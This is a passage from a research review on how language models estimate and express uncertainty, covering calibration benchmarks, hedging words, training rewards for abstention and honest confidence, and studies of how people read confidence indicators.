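Wang and Zhang converted hedges to numbers with a fixed list, whereas Tao and colleagues had a model rate each response in context. A fixed list gives the same number to a "might" about the answer and a "might" about a side issue. The two studies also used different question formats, so their results are compatible, and neither supports a general claim that words are better or worse than numbers.

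Combining five responses improved all four methods on average, but it can worsen calibration when a model is almost always right. GPT-5-mini answered 95.6% of one set of conversational questions correctly, and its stated confidence after a single response had a calibration error of 1.0 points. With five responses, the error rose to 10.8 points, probably because a few stray answers lowered its confidence below its accuracy.

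The methods that only compare sampled answers had average AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.78. For GPT-5-mini on TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.71 with five samples, while a single response with several candidates had 0.83. Vashurin and colleagues, however, had found that sampling methods clearly beat stated confidence on TriviaQA, even for GPT-4o-mini. Newer models may be better at judging their own answers, but the prompts also improved, so the cause of the difference is uncertain.

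Tao and colleagues also found that later training and step-by-step reasoning improved uncertainty estimates. Nakkiran and colleagues found that both made calibration worse, but they used a different measure, which was how often a model repeated an answer. A base model can be well calibrated by that measure without being able to state a sensible percentage when asked.

### Good calibration on one task and poor calibration on another

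Results from 2026 suggest that how well a model is calibrated depends on the task. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy at spotting AI-generated portraits. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the same model answered questions as an agent and stated about 98% confidence, but was right only about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was 5.7 points underconfident on the portraits. On the agent's questions it was close to calibrated, but became mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

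Calibration can also differ between types of question within one subject. According to *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had calibration errors of 3.3 and 2.2 points on multiple-choice questions about scientific mechanisms. When asked whether a future advance was feasible, every model tested was overconfident, with errors between 16 and 31 points.

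*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models and one human tester by Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1, a wrong one counts as 0, and lower scores are better. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, at 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had a better Brier score, at 0.103. The human answered only 70.5% of questions correctly but scored 0.105. Stating 70.5% confidence for every answer would have given the human 0.208, so the human owed much of the good score to knowing which answers were likely to be right. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score of someone who guesses among four options and always states 25%.

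Different statistics can even lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a model for the probability that it could resolve each of 87 open mathematical conjectures. Its average estimate was 62%, but it resolved only nine (10%), and the calibration error was 51 points. Yet the AUROC was 0.714. The model resolved three of the eight conjectures it rated at 80–89%, but only two of the 42 it rated at 50–59%.

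This ranking could help someone choose which conjectures to attempt first, but using the estimates to predict the number of solutions would give a figure six times too high. With only nine successes, the AUROC has a margin of error of about ±0.2, so the evidence that the ranking is useful is weak, while the evidence for overconfidence is much stronger.

### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that AI developers often use to compare models. Scale Labs ranks models on it by accuracy and also publishes a calibration error based on each model's stated confidence. This error is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy across confidence bins, so large gaps count for more than in the ECE.

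In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) analysed four models in April 2025. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Scale's figures from 18 February 2026 for a later group of models. None of these later models is now its developer's newest.

| Model | Figures from | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | April 2025 | 8.0% | 83 |
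| o3-mini (text questions only) | April 2025 | 13.4% | 80 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 18.1% | 57 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 20.3% | 34 |
| Kimi K2.5 | February 2026 | 24.4% | 67 |
| GPT-5 Pro | February 2026 | 31.6% | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34.4% | 46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 45.9% | 50 |

o3 had the lowest calibration error, 34, but its stated confidence was almost useless. When Han and colleagues replaced it with random numbers between 0 and 100, the error was 36, which was not significantly worse. The values o3 stated were spread almost evenly over that range, with no strong visible relation to accuracy. On a very hard exam, a model can lower its calibration error just by stating lower confidence.

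They then tested o3 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to see whether it was also less confident on easy questions. It was right 96.7% of the time but stated an average confidence of 84%, with an error of 24 points. Asking it to explain its confidence cut the error to 9 points, even though it still gave no explanation. Calibration results therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model.

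Gemini 3.1 Pro's calibration error is about what it would get by stating 96% confidence in every answer. Some of this may be due to errors in the exam, since a confident right answer counts as overconfidence if the answer key is wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty questions and answers and retested Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier model. The corrections reduced the model's measured overconfidence, but most of it remained. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 48%, and its calibration error fell from 56 to 49. On the revised questions alone, the error fell from 74 to 45.

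### Agreement is not truth

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that mainstream uncertainty scores can't serve as a safeguard because they measure whether a model's answers agree, not whether they are true. They class semantic entropy and EigV as unsupervised clustering, which finds groups in data without information about which group is correct. In an example from slides by Chen and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" three times instead of Canberra, and these scores show no uncertainty.

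The obvious reply is that agreement predicts correctness well enough in practice, as the AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.78 suggest. Chen and colleagues answer that such averages are dominated by easy cases, in which the model is visibly unsure of its errors. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose a model gives 70 right answers, all unanimous across samples, and 30 wrong ones, of which 20 vary and 10 are unanimous. The score ranks the varying errors perfectly and ties on the others, so

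$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \tfrac{20}{30}\times 1 + \tfrac{10}{30}\times \tfrac12 \approx 0.83.$$

This is better than the sampling methods' average result, but the score still misses a third of the errors. Discarding every answer that varied would nevertheless raise accuracy from 70% to 87.5%. The benchmarks therefore show that agreement is useful for filtering, but they can't refute the objection that it misses errors the model repeats. Simhi and colleagues found such errors directly in small models.

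The objection is less convincing for methods that ask a model to judge its answer. Chen and colleagues apply it to P(True) because answers with high and low scores form separate clusters in the model's hidden states. But a score that tracked truth perfectly could produce the same clusters. On TriviaQA, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence ranked answers better than agreement among its samples did, so stated confidence seems to contain some information that agreement lacks.

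They also compared which questions different methods flag. On a set of science questions, they took the 10% most uncertain by semantic entropy and the 10% most uncertain by EigV, then divided the number of questions in both sets by the number in either. The result was 0.13. The same calculation for semantic entropy and P(True) gave 0.08, and two random selections would give about 0.05. This low overlap is a good reason to distrust any single score on a particular question. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that the methods all do the same thing, since semantic entropy and EigV should then flag many of the same questions.

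Another reply is that uncertainty scores are meant to measure belief. If a model is certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia, an uncertainty score of zero is accurate, and the error is in the model's knowledge. Chen and colleagues accept that measuring belief is useful for research, but point out that users need to know whether the answer is right, and that researchers already judge the scores against correctness. Their objection seems right for any score that a developer presents as protection against errors.

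They say a better test would measure how many errors a score catches when it raises false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of right answers. This would expose confident errors but require far larger tests than usual. With the 500 questions per dataset that Wang and Zhang used, a single false alarm would exceed the limit. They also want researchers to try scores first on code and mathematics, where running a program or checking a final answer can replace a fallible judge.

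### Tests where the right probability is known

A normal question has one outcome, which isn't enough to determine whether 70% or 90% was the right confidence. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by using simulated cases about peer review, company defaults and an AI worker that may be leaking a secret. They wrote the rules that generate the cases, so they can calculate each probability exactly.

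In the leak cases, the secret is one letter. Half the time, the worker copies it into a fixed position in a 16-letter identifier, and otherwise the identifier is random. The model sees the identifier and a range of $m$ letters that includes the secret. If the letter in that position is outside the range, there was no leak. If it is inside, that letter had a chance of $1/m$ with a leak and $1/26$ without one, so

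$$P(\text{leak}) = \frac{1/m}{1/m + 1/26} = \frac{26}{26+m}.$$

For a range of eight letters, this is 76.5%. The model isn't told which position matters and has to infer it from labelled examples.

Dai and colleagues measure the difference between the true probability $p$ and the model's probability $q$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL} = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

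The error score is zero only if the stated probability equals the true one. Stating 95% when the truth is 76.5% gives a score of about 0.20. Among 16 models given 25 examples each, GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average score on peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best on the other two subjects. More examples didn't always help. On peer review, GPT-5.6 Luna's average rose from 0.20 with no examples to 0.41 with 50. Over the same range, the average for Jev, a model built to output probabilities, fell from 0.25 to 0.20.

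This design can also test the calibration measures themselves. Dai and colleagues applied a measure of the worst gap across subgroups to the exact probabilities, and the result was a positive error at every sample size they tried. Ordinary calibration error has the same problem. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 50 answers at 70% confidence, the observed accuracy will differ from 70% by about five points on average, just by chance. Differences of a point or two between models in a small test may therefore be due to chance.

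In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) used simpler cases with known probabilities, such as "Flip a coin" and "Roll a six-sided die". They ran ten such prompts five times each on GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model, then repeated them with words such as "fair" or "uniformly at random" added. Every response was a possible outcome, but both models always answered "heads" for the coin and "4" for the die. GPT-4.1 gave "heads" a token probability of almost 100%, and adding "fair" barely changed that.

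The prompt asked GPT-4.1 for an outcome, and the token probability measures how likely the model is to write a given word, so this result doesn't show that the model believes coins always land heads. But a program that used token probabilities or repeated samples as its uncertainty score would report near certainty about a coin toss. These scores can therefore miss uncertainty in the world as well as errors in the model's knowledge.

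### When a question has two right answers

Single-answer tests leave out ambiguous questions or mark them badly. Suppose a test included the question about colleges in Rochester, with a reference list for New York. A model that listed real colleges in Rochester, Minnesota would be marked wrong. If its samples were split between the two cities, a high uncertainty score would be credited with detecting an error, although the model had made no factual mistake. A low score would also count as a success if every sample listed colleges in New York, even though the user might have meant Minnesota.

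A method could therefore do very well on all of these benchmarks without being able to tell whether a question is unclear or the model doesn't know the answer. Removing ambiguous questions makes the marking fairer, but leaves no cases where a clarifying question would be the best reply.

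## Experiments on the words models use for doubt, and on training them

A calibrated hedge matches how often the model is right, and a faithful one matches the model's own measured confidence. A model can pass either test and fail the other on the same questions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 50 of them, it gives the same answer in every sample and is right on 40. On the other 50, only half of its samples agree with its answer, and it is right on 20. If it writes "probably" before all 100 answers and readers take this to mean 60%, the hedge is calibrated, because 60 answers are right. But it isn't faithful, because the model uses the same word for answers it always gives and answers it gives half the time.

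If the model instead gives the first 50 answers without hedging and labels the rest "fifty-fifty", its wording is perfectly faithful. The calibration error is now 15 points, because the unhedged answers are right 80% of the time and the "fifty-fifty" answers are right 40% of the time.

### Measuring faithful expression

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, introduced the usual score for faithful expression. It divides a response into $N$ claims and compares the decisiveness of each claim's wording with the model's confidence in it:

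$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A_n) - \mathrm{conf}(A_n)\bigr|.$$

Too much hedging and too little both lower the score.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) applied this score to 16 models on ten datasets. Gemini 2.0 Flash split each response into claims and rated the wording of each from 0 to 1. The model under test then answered the same question 20 more times, and Gemini gave each new answer 1 point if it supported the claim, 0 if it contradicted it and 0.5 if it didn't address it. The average measured the model's confidence in that claim.

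One of their examples is "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961". Suppose all 20 new answers support the first claim, while 12 support the birth year, 4 contradict it and 4 leave it out. Confidence in the year is then 0.7. If Gemini rates "possibly" at 0.4, the gap is 0.3 for the year and zero for the first claim, so $F$ is 0.85. An answer that leaves out a claim counts as half support, so in long answers a detail that the model rarely mentions gets a confidence near 50%, even if the model never contradicts it.

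Gemini's ratings of hedges correlated at about 0.67 with people's average ratings. This is much better than the 0.21 that Liu and colleagues got with an earlier prompt, but still leaves more than half of the variation in the human ratings unexplained.

For a whole dataset, they averaged $F$ over ten levels of confidence with equal weight. Otherwise a model that is nearly always confident could score well by never hedging. With this weighting, a model that never hedges gets about

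$$\int_0^1 v\,dv = 0.5,$$

where $v$ is its confidence. When the prompt didn't ask for uncertainty, the 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. They often sounded almost completely certain even when their samples disagreed widely. With the best of several simple requests to express doubt, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62, and the exact wording of the request made little difference.

Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write longer instructions. These described the model as highly aware of what it does and doesn't know, and gave examples of hedges. A further test left out the description and kept only the part about hedging. These are the results on PopQA, a set of factual questions, with the instructions that GPT-4o wrote:

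| Model | Simple request | Hedging instructions only | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The gains are consistent, and people preferred the new responses to those from the simple request in 83% of comparisons. But a model could get a similar score without knowing anything about its own confidence. If it worded every claim as a 50% guess, its score would be

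$$1 - \int_0^1 \left|v - \tfrac12\right| dv = 0.75,$$

which is as high as any score in the table. The scores therefore can't show whether the instructions made models hedge in the right places or just hedge more. A correlation between wording and confidence would be better evidence. With the simpler prompts, the correlation across datasets was below 0.25 for 14 of the 16 models.

Methods that aim at calibration didn't help with faithful expression. One, which prompts the model to list relevant facts and reflect before giving its confidence, lowered GPT-4o mini's score on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.21. This drop probably exaggerates the harm, because the answers must have been bunched into a few confidence levels. If all ten levels had occurred, even the worst possible wording would have scored about 0.25.

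### Turning hedges into numbers

A fixed list that matches hedges to percentages doesn't cover sentences like "I'm fairly sure, though I could be mixing him up with his brother". In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to read the whole sentence and give it a confidence score from 0 to 100.

They had GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write answers at five levels of confidence, and paid online workers to rate 10,000 of the sentences, with five ratings for each. They discarded ratings far from the average for the sentence's confidence level, and used the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings as a test set. Their small model was typically off by about 7 points on these sentences, compared with 14 for GPT-5 with a direct prompt and 17 with the earlier prompt from Yona and colleagues.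 The small model also runs on a local computer at almost no cost.

The filtering probably makes this task look easier than it is, because it kept only about a quarter of the ratings and discarded those furthest from the average. Tao and colleagues say that 30% and 70% are both reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple", and no single number can be close to both.

They used the small model to score hedges on SimpleQA's difficult factual questions. Here are some of the AUROCs, with calibration errors in percentage points in brackets:

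| Model | Hedges, plain question | Hedges, when asked to hedge if unsure | Stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 (47) | 0.53 (47) | 0.72 (43) |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 (48) | 0.81 (34) | 0.81 (29) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 (54) | 0.82 (20) | 0.49 (49) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 (58) | 0.57 (43) | 0.56 (68) |

GPT-5's hedges were almost useless for finding errors, even when it was asked to hedge, while its numerical confidence estimates were fairly informative. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the opposite pattern. Some of the improvement from asking for hedges may come from abstention. The AUROC counts "I don't know" as an answer with zero confidence, so a model can score higher by declining difficult questions even if its hedges are no better.

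### From a number back to a hedge

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single number for a hedge with a range of readings, represented by a Beta distribution. This is a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its mean $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ is the average reading, and the sum $\alpha+\beta$ is larger when readers agree more. With $\alpha = 14$ and $\beta = 6$, the average reading is 70% and the standard deviation is 10 points. With $\alpha = 1.4$ and $\beta = 0.6$, the average is still 70%, but the standard deviation is about 26 points.

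Their method uses these distributions to rewrite a model's answer with a better hedge:

1. Estimate a distribution for the original answer, either from its wording or from samples or token probabilities.
2. Correct the mean $\mu$ using questions with known answers. The corrected mean is $\mu' = \sigma(w\,\mathrm{logit}(\mu) + b)$, where $\mathrm{logit}(\mu) = \ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$, $\sigma$ is its inverse, and $w$ and $b$ are fitted constants. If $w$ is 0.5 and $b$ is −0.5, for example, 90% becomes about 65%.
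3. Look up the five hedges whose distributions are closest to the corrected one.
4. Have a language model rewrite the answer, using these hedges as a guide.

On three question sets and five open models, the rewritten answers had calibration errors 45% to 59% lower on average than the originals when the distribution came from grouping samples by meaning. Without the lookup, the rewriting model received only the corrected distribution and had to choose its own hedge, and its wording matched the intended confidence less closely.

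Three small language models served as the readers in this experiment. They rated the hedges for the lookup list and later rated the rewritten answers, so if they rated "presumably" wrongly, the same mistake would affect both the method and its test. Yeh and colleagues checked these raters against the human ratings from Tao and colleagues, which reduces this concern.

Rewriting for calibration can also make an answer less faithful to the model's own confidence. If a model gives the same answer in 95% of samples but such answers are right only 65% of the time, the method will add "probably", which is more useful to the reader but understates the model's confidence. Yeh and colleagues use "faithfulness" differently, to mean how little a reader would be surprised on learning whether the answer was right. By that definition, a confidently worded error is unfaithful even if the model was as confident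 as the wording.

### Whether "likely" keeps its meaning

Learning from experience that a model's "likely" means 80% helps a reader on a new subject only if it means 80% there too. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) tests this by defining the confidence of a marker, such as "likely", as the accuracy of the answers that contain it. This accuracy changed considerably between datasets, following the model's overall accuracy, as one would expect if the model used "likely" about equally often on easy and hard questions. If such a model were right on 80% of one dataset and 40% of another, its "likely" answers would be right roughly 80% of the time on the first and 40% on the second. The ranking of markers by accuracy also varied between datasets.

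A consistent order would have let a user treat "likely" as safer than "possibly" without knowing what percentage either stands for. Comparing markers also depends on which phrases count as the same marker. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses a language model to merge variants with the same meaning, so "possible" and "possibly" count as one marker, while "not certain" and "uncertain" stay separate.

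A model may rank phrases by confidence differently from ordinary English. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists phrases with their average probabilities for GPT-4o on science questions, and "I think" is at 0.71, above "almost certain" at 0.68 and "I'm confident" at 0.65. Small differences between phrases are unreliable, though, because some of the values may rest on very few answers. Several phrases share the same value, and the list includes "because".

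Longer answers add another difficulty, because a model has to decide which of many claims to hedge. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark covering more than 1,000 people, places and other subjects in five domains. The benchmark pairs short questions about each subject with a request for a longer text covering the same facts. If a model says it doesn't know a scientist's birthplace when asked directly but states one without hedging in a biography, the problem is in how it writes long answers, since it expressed the doubt in a short one.

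In *UNCLE*, Yang and colleagues told models to express uncertainty about anything they were unsure of, but the models still failed to do this properly in long texts. Better prompts and further training both helped, and training helped more.

### Training on hedged examples

The most direct way to train a model to express doubt is to train it on answers that already contain suitable hedges. *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (2024) describes an early version of this, where the model always answers and learns to add a phrase that reflects how often answers with similar uncertainty are right.

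Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to hedge according to its own uncertainty. For each of 200 SimpleQA questions, they sampled ten answers, computed the semantic entropy and converted it to one of five levels. They then paired each question with 40 sentences that larger models had written at that level, which gave 8,000 training examples. They tested the model on the remaining SimpleQA questions with a prompt that didn't ask for hedges. Training raised the AUROC of the model's hedges from 0.48 to 0.58 but barely changed the calibration error, which went from 78 to 76 points. Asking the untrained model to hedge gave a higher AUROC, 0.66.

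The small change in calibration fits the difference between the two tests. The training examples matched hedges to the spread of the model's samples, so they trained the model to express its uncertainty faithfully. When the model repeats the same wrong answer, a faithful hedge will still sound much too confident.

### Why guessing pays

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model tries many answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. What the model learns about doubt therefore depends on how the program scores wrong answers and "I don't know".

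Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring answers teaches models to bluff. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then scores $p$ on average, so guessing is never worse than abstaining, even if the model is guessing a stranger's birthday and has about one chance in 365 of being right. Developers face the same incentive because they want their models to do well on benchmarks scored this way.

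Suppose one model answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 60 right, while another gets 58 right and 2 wrong, and abstains on 40. The usual marking puts the first model ahead by 60 points to 58, although it made 20 times as many errors. If the marking deducted 3 points for each wrong answer, the first model would score −60 and the second 52.

The penalty determines how sure a model should be before it answers. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, the expected score from answering is

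$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p > t$. A threshold of 75% therefore corresponds to a penalty of 3 points.

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the confidence threshold for answering in their instructions. They want this change in widely used benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench, because adding a separate hallucination test would not remove the incentive to guess on the others. They also note that a language model used as a grader may accept a bluff as correct, which strengthens that incentive.

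The argument about incentives seems right, but it applies only to errors the model has some reason to doubt. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models also give wrong answers by repeating common misconceptions, not just by guessing. It also notes that strict marking can reject a valid answer that isn't on the list of accepted ones. With a 3-point penalty for wrong answers, this marking error lowers the model's score by 4 points, compared with 1 point if there were no penalty.

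Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a model could learn this rule. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using exactly this penalty and the instructions that Kalai and colleagues had proposed. They drew a new threshold at random for each problem and stated it in the prompt. Training made the model abstain more often, but the threshold had little effect on its behavior. It declined too many questions at a threshold of 0%, where it should always have answered, and was still overconfident near 100%.

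These were preliminary tests on one small model, and they don't refute the proposal, which is mainly about how benchmarks score answers. But they show that training on a score can fail to produce the right behaviour even when the score rewards it in theory.

A simpler approach is to give a fixed reward for "I don't know". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward controlled the trade-off between avoiding wrong answers and keeping accuracy. But a fixed reward trains the model to use only one confidence threshold for answering, while a user might want a guess about a film and near certainty about a drug dose.

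### Scoring rules that reward honesty

Another option is for the model to answer every question and state its confidence, leaving users to apply their own thresholds. This requires a score that is best when the stated confidence is honest, which statisticians call a proper scoring rule. The Brier score is one example. If the true chance of being right is $p$ and the model states $q$, its expected loss is

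$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The second term doesn't depend on $q$, so the expected loss is smallest at $q = p$. If the true chance is 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an expected loss of 0.24, and stating 0.9 gives 0.33.

Squaring the error is essential. If the loss were the distance between the stated confidence and the outcome, a model that is right 60% of the time would have an average loss of 0.48 by stating 0.6 but only 0.40 by stating 1. Training with that loss would teach it to exaggerate its confidence.

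The Brier loss alone has a loophole, because a model could give an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence and lose nothing. Wu and colleagues therefore reward correctness as well. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, their reward is

$$R = y - (q-y)^2 = 2qy - q^2.$$

A deliberate error with 0% confidence now earns nothing, while an honest attempt with a 60% chance of success earns 0.36 on average.

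Wu and colleagues derived this reward from the penalties for guessing. They considered users with every possible threshold $t$, assumed that a user accepts the answer if $q \geq t$, and rescaled the scores so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention $2t-1$. For a right answer, the average over all thresholds is

$$\int_0^q 1\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2q - q^2,$$

and the same calculation for a wrong answer gives $-q^2$. The model thus learns to suit all thresholds at once, instead of seeing a different one with each problem.

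This version of the training worked much better. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, ordinary training, which rewards only right answers, gave 36% accuracy, an AUROC of 0.79 and a calibration error of 56 points. The new reward gave 40% accuracy, an AUROC of 0.90 and a calibration error of 18 points. GPT-5 was far more accurate, at 68%, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.71.

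They also trained models to give a confidence for each step of a solution, using labels only for the final answer. One version applied the reward to the product of the step confidences. A wrong ten-step solution could then get a suitably low overall confidence of 11% with every step at 80%. Another version used the lowest step confidence, so the model had to give at least one step 11% to get the same overall confidence. This version was better at identifying wrong steps, with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the product and 0.62 before training.

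### A final score or a warning along the way

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, compared two ways for a model to express doubt. The model can give a confidence score after its final answer, or it can write a special marker during its reasoning whenever a step seems unreliable. In one of their examples, a model is asked where the founder of the National Women's Party was born. It correctly names Alice Paul as the founder, then writes the marker because it doesn't know her birthplace. A user who saw only a final score of 10% would know not to trust the answer, but not which fact to look up.

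For the final score, they trained an open model with 8 billion parameters, using the same reward as Wu and colleagues. On factual questions, its average confidence fell from 87% to 40%, close to its accuracy of 36%, and its calibration error fell from 38 to 5 points. The share of errors with confidence above 70% fell from 89% to 4%. Training the model on examples with suitable confidence scores also reduced overconfidence but made the answers less accurate.

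For the marker, the rewards were as follows, with an extra penalty for using it more than twice:

| Answer | Without marker | With marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong | −2 | 0 |

An answer with probability $p$ of being right scores $5p - 2(1-p)$ on average without the marker and $3.5p$ with it, so the marker raises the average score when $p$ is below about 57%.

Accuracy across several factual question sets rose from 18% to 29% after training, but this may be mostly because more responses followed the required format. Before training, only 59% of responses contained the final answer line needed for marking, and afterwards almost all did. Among responses with that line, accuracy was about 30% before training and 29% after.

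The marker also became more common in right answers. The reported averages imply that it appeared in about 46% of wrong answers and 3% of right ones before training, and in about 82% and 36% afterwards. Training therefore meant that the marker flagged many more errors but also raised many more false alarms. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much effort it takes to check the flagged answers.

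Guo and colleagues tested one such use, in which doubt triggers a search for relevant documents. Without searching, 26% of answers were exactly right, and searching every time raised this only to 28%. A model that searched when its final score was low reached 42% and searched for 48% of questions. Using the marker to decide when to search gave 41%, with searches for 61% of questions. Since the final score did slightly better with fewer searches, the marker's main advantage is that it shows where the problem arose. Some of these gains may come from the training itself, which changed the models' answers as well as their decisions to search.

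### Transfer to new tasks

The gains from training partly carry over to new tasks. Wu and colleagues tested their mathematics model on the factual questions of SimpleQA without further training:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 6% | 0.56 | 82 |
| Small model after mathematics training | 6% | 0.70 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 0.56 | 45 |
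| GPT-5 | 44% | 0.84 | 10 |

They conclude that calibration is a skill a model can learn independently of factual knowledge. Ranking improved while accuracy didn't rise, which supports this. But an error of 46 points is still very large. The model was right about 6% of the time, so its average confidence was probably around 50%, and it would have been far better calibrated if it had stated 6% for every answer. The model matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is much larger, mainly because Gemini was also very overconfident.

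Results for hedges were similarly mixed. After Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on SimpleQA, the AUROC of its hedges on a different set, NQ-Open, rose from 0.50 to 0.73, a larger gain than on SimpleQA. The rewriting method of Yeh and colleagues also helped when they fitted the correction on one question set and used it on another. It reduced calibration error by 30% to 62% when the distribution came from grouping samples by meaning, but by only 12% to 47% when it came from the answer's wording. They explain that such a correction transfers when the model errs in the same direction on both sets, for example when it is overconfident on both.

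The same correction can make models underconfident on easier questions. The final-score model of Guo and colleagues was well calibrated on some question sets, but on TriviaQA, the easiest of the five, its average confidence was about 48% and its accuracy was 68%. Training had replaced overconfidence with underconfidence on that set, so the model's calibration error fell only from 24 to 21 points.

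## Studies of how people read a model's confidence

Even a well-calibrated hedge helps only if readers use it to accept right answers and question wrong ones. Researchers test this by showing people a model's answers and recording what they think or do. Reliance means using a model's answer, and overreliance usually means using a wrong one. If a hedge makes people reject more answers, right and wrong equally, it reduces overreliance without helping them tell the two apart.

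Reliance also differs from trust. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice, and one can change without the other. *PaperTrail* (2026) had 26 people try an interface that linked a model's claims to the evidence for them. Their stated trust in the model fell, but their reliance on it didn't change significantly. The study may have been too small to detect a small change in reliance, but the result is a reason not to infer behaviour from questions about trust.

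### What people think "confidence" means

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) combined interviews, a survey and an experiment. The eight interviewees were American chatbot users aged 16 to 29. All wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

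These interpretations lead to different behaviour. Someone who reads "85% confident" as a probability expects about one in seven such answers to be wrong. Someone who reads it as "already checked" has no reason to look anything up, and would be misled even by a perfectly calibrated score.

The survey covered 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. For health advice, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident, compared with 42% for role-play and games. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of their least common ways to check an answer. They more often searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources.

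In the experiment, 5,151 people each saw a screenshot of one exchange with a chatbot, about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots showed a right answer and others a wrong one. Some had no confidence indicator or only source icons. Others showed high or low confidence as a short label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach" with source icons. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether the answer was right, and rated it again.

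People who saw a confidence indicator rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 out of 5 on average when it showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. Right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62. The confidence shown therefore affected ratings about as much as the answer's actual correctness did, and neither affected them much. Labels produced slightly more trust than percentages, although most interviewees had preferred percentages.

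Once people knew whether the answer was right, the type of indicator had no significant effect on trust. This is unsurprising, because an indicator is only a clue to whether the answer is right, and they already knew. The result is weak evidence about ordinary use, where nobody tells people whether the answer is right.

Warren and colleagues suggest that developers should prefer cautious indicators, because confident errors were especially damaging to trust. The evidence is fairly weak. Trust fell by 0.57 points on average after a high-confidence indicator and by 0.41 after a low-confidence one. Part of this difference may be because trust started higher with the high-confidence indicator. The difference is also small compared with the effect of correctness, since trust rose by 0.45 points for right answers and fell by 1.42 for wrong ones.

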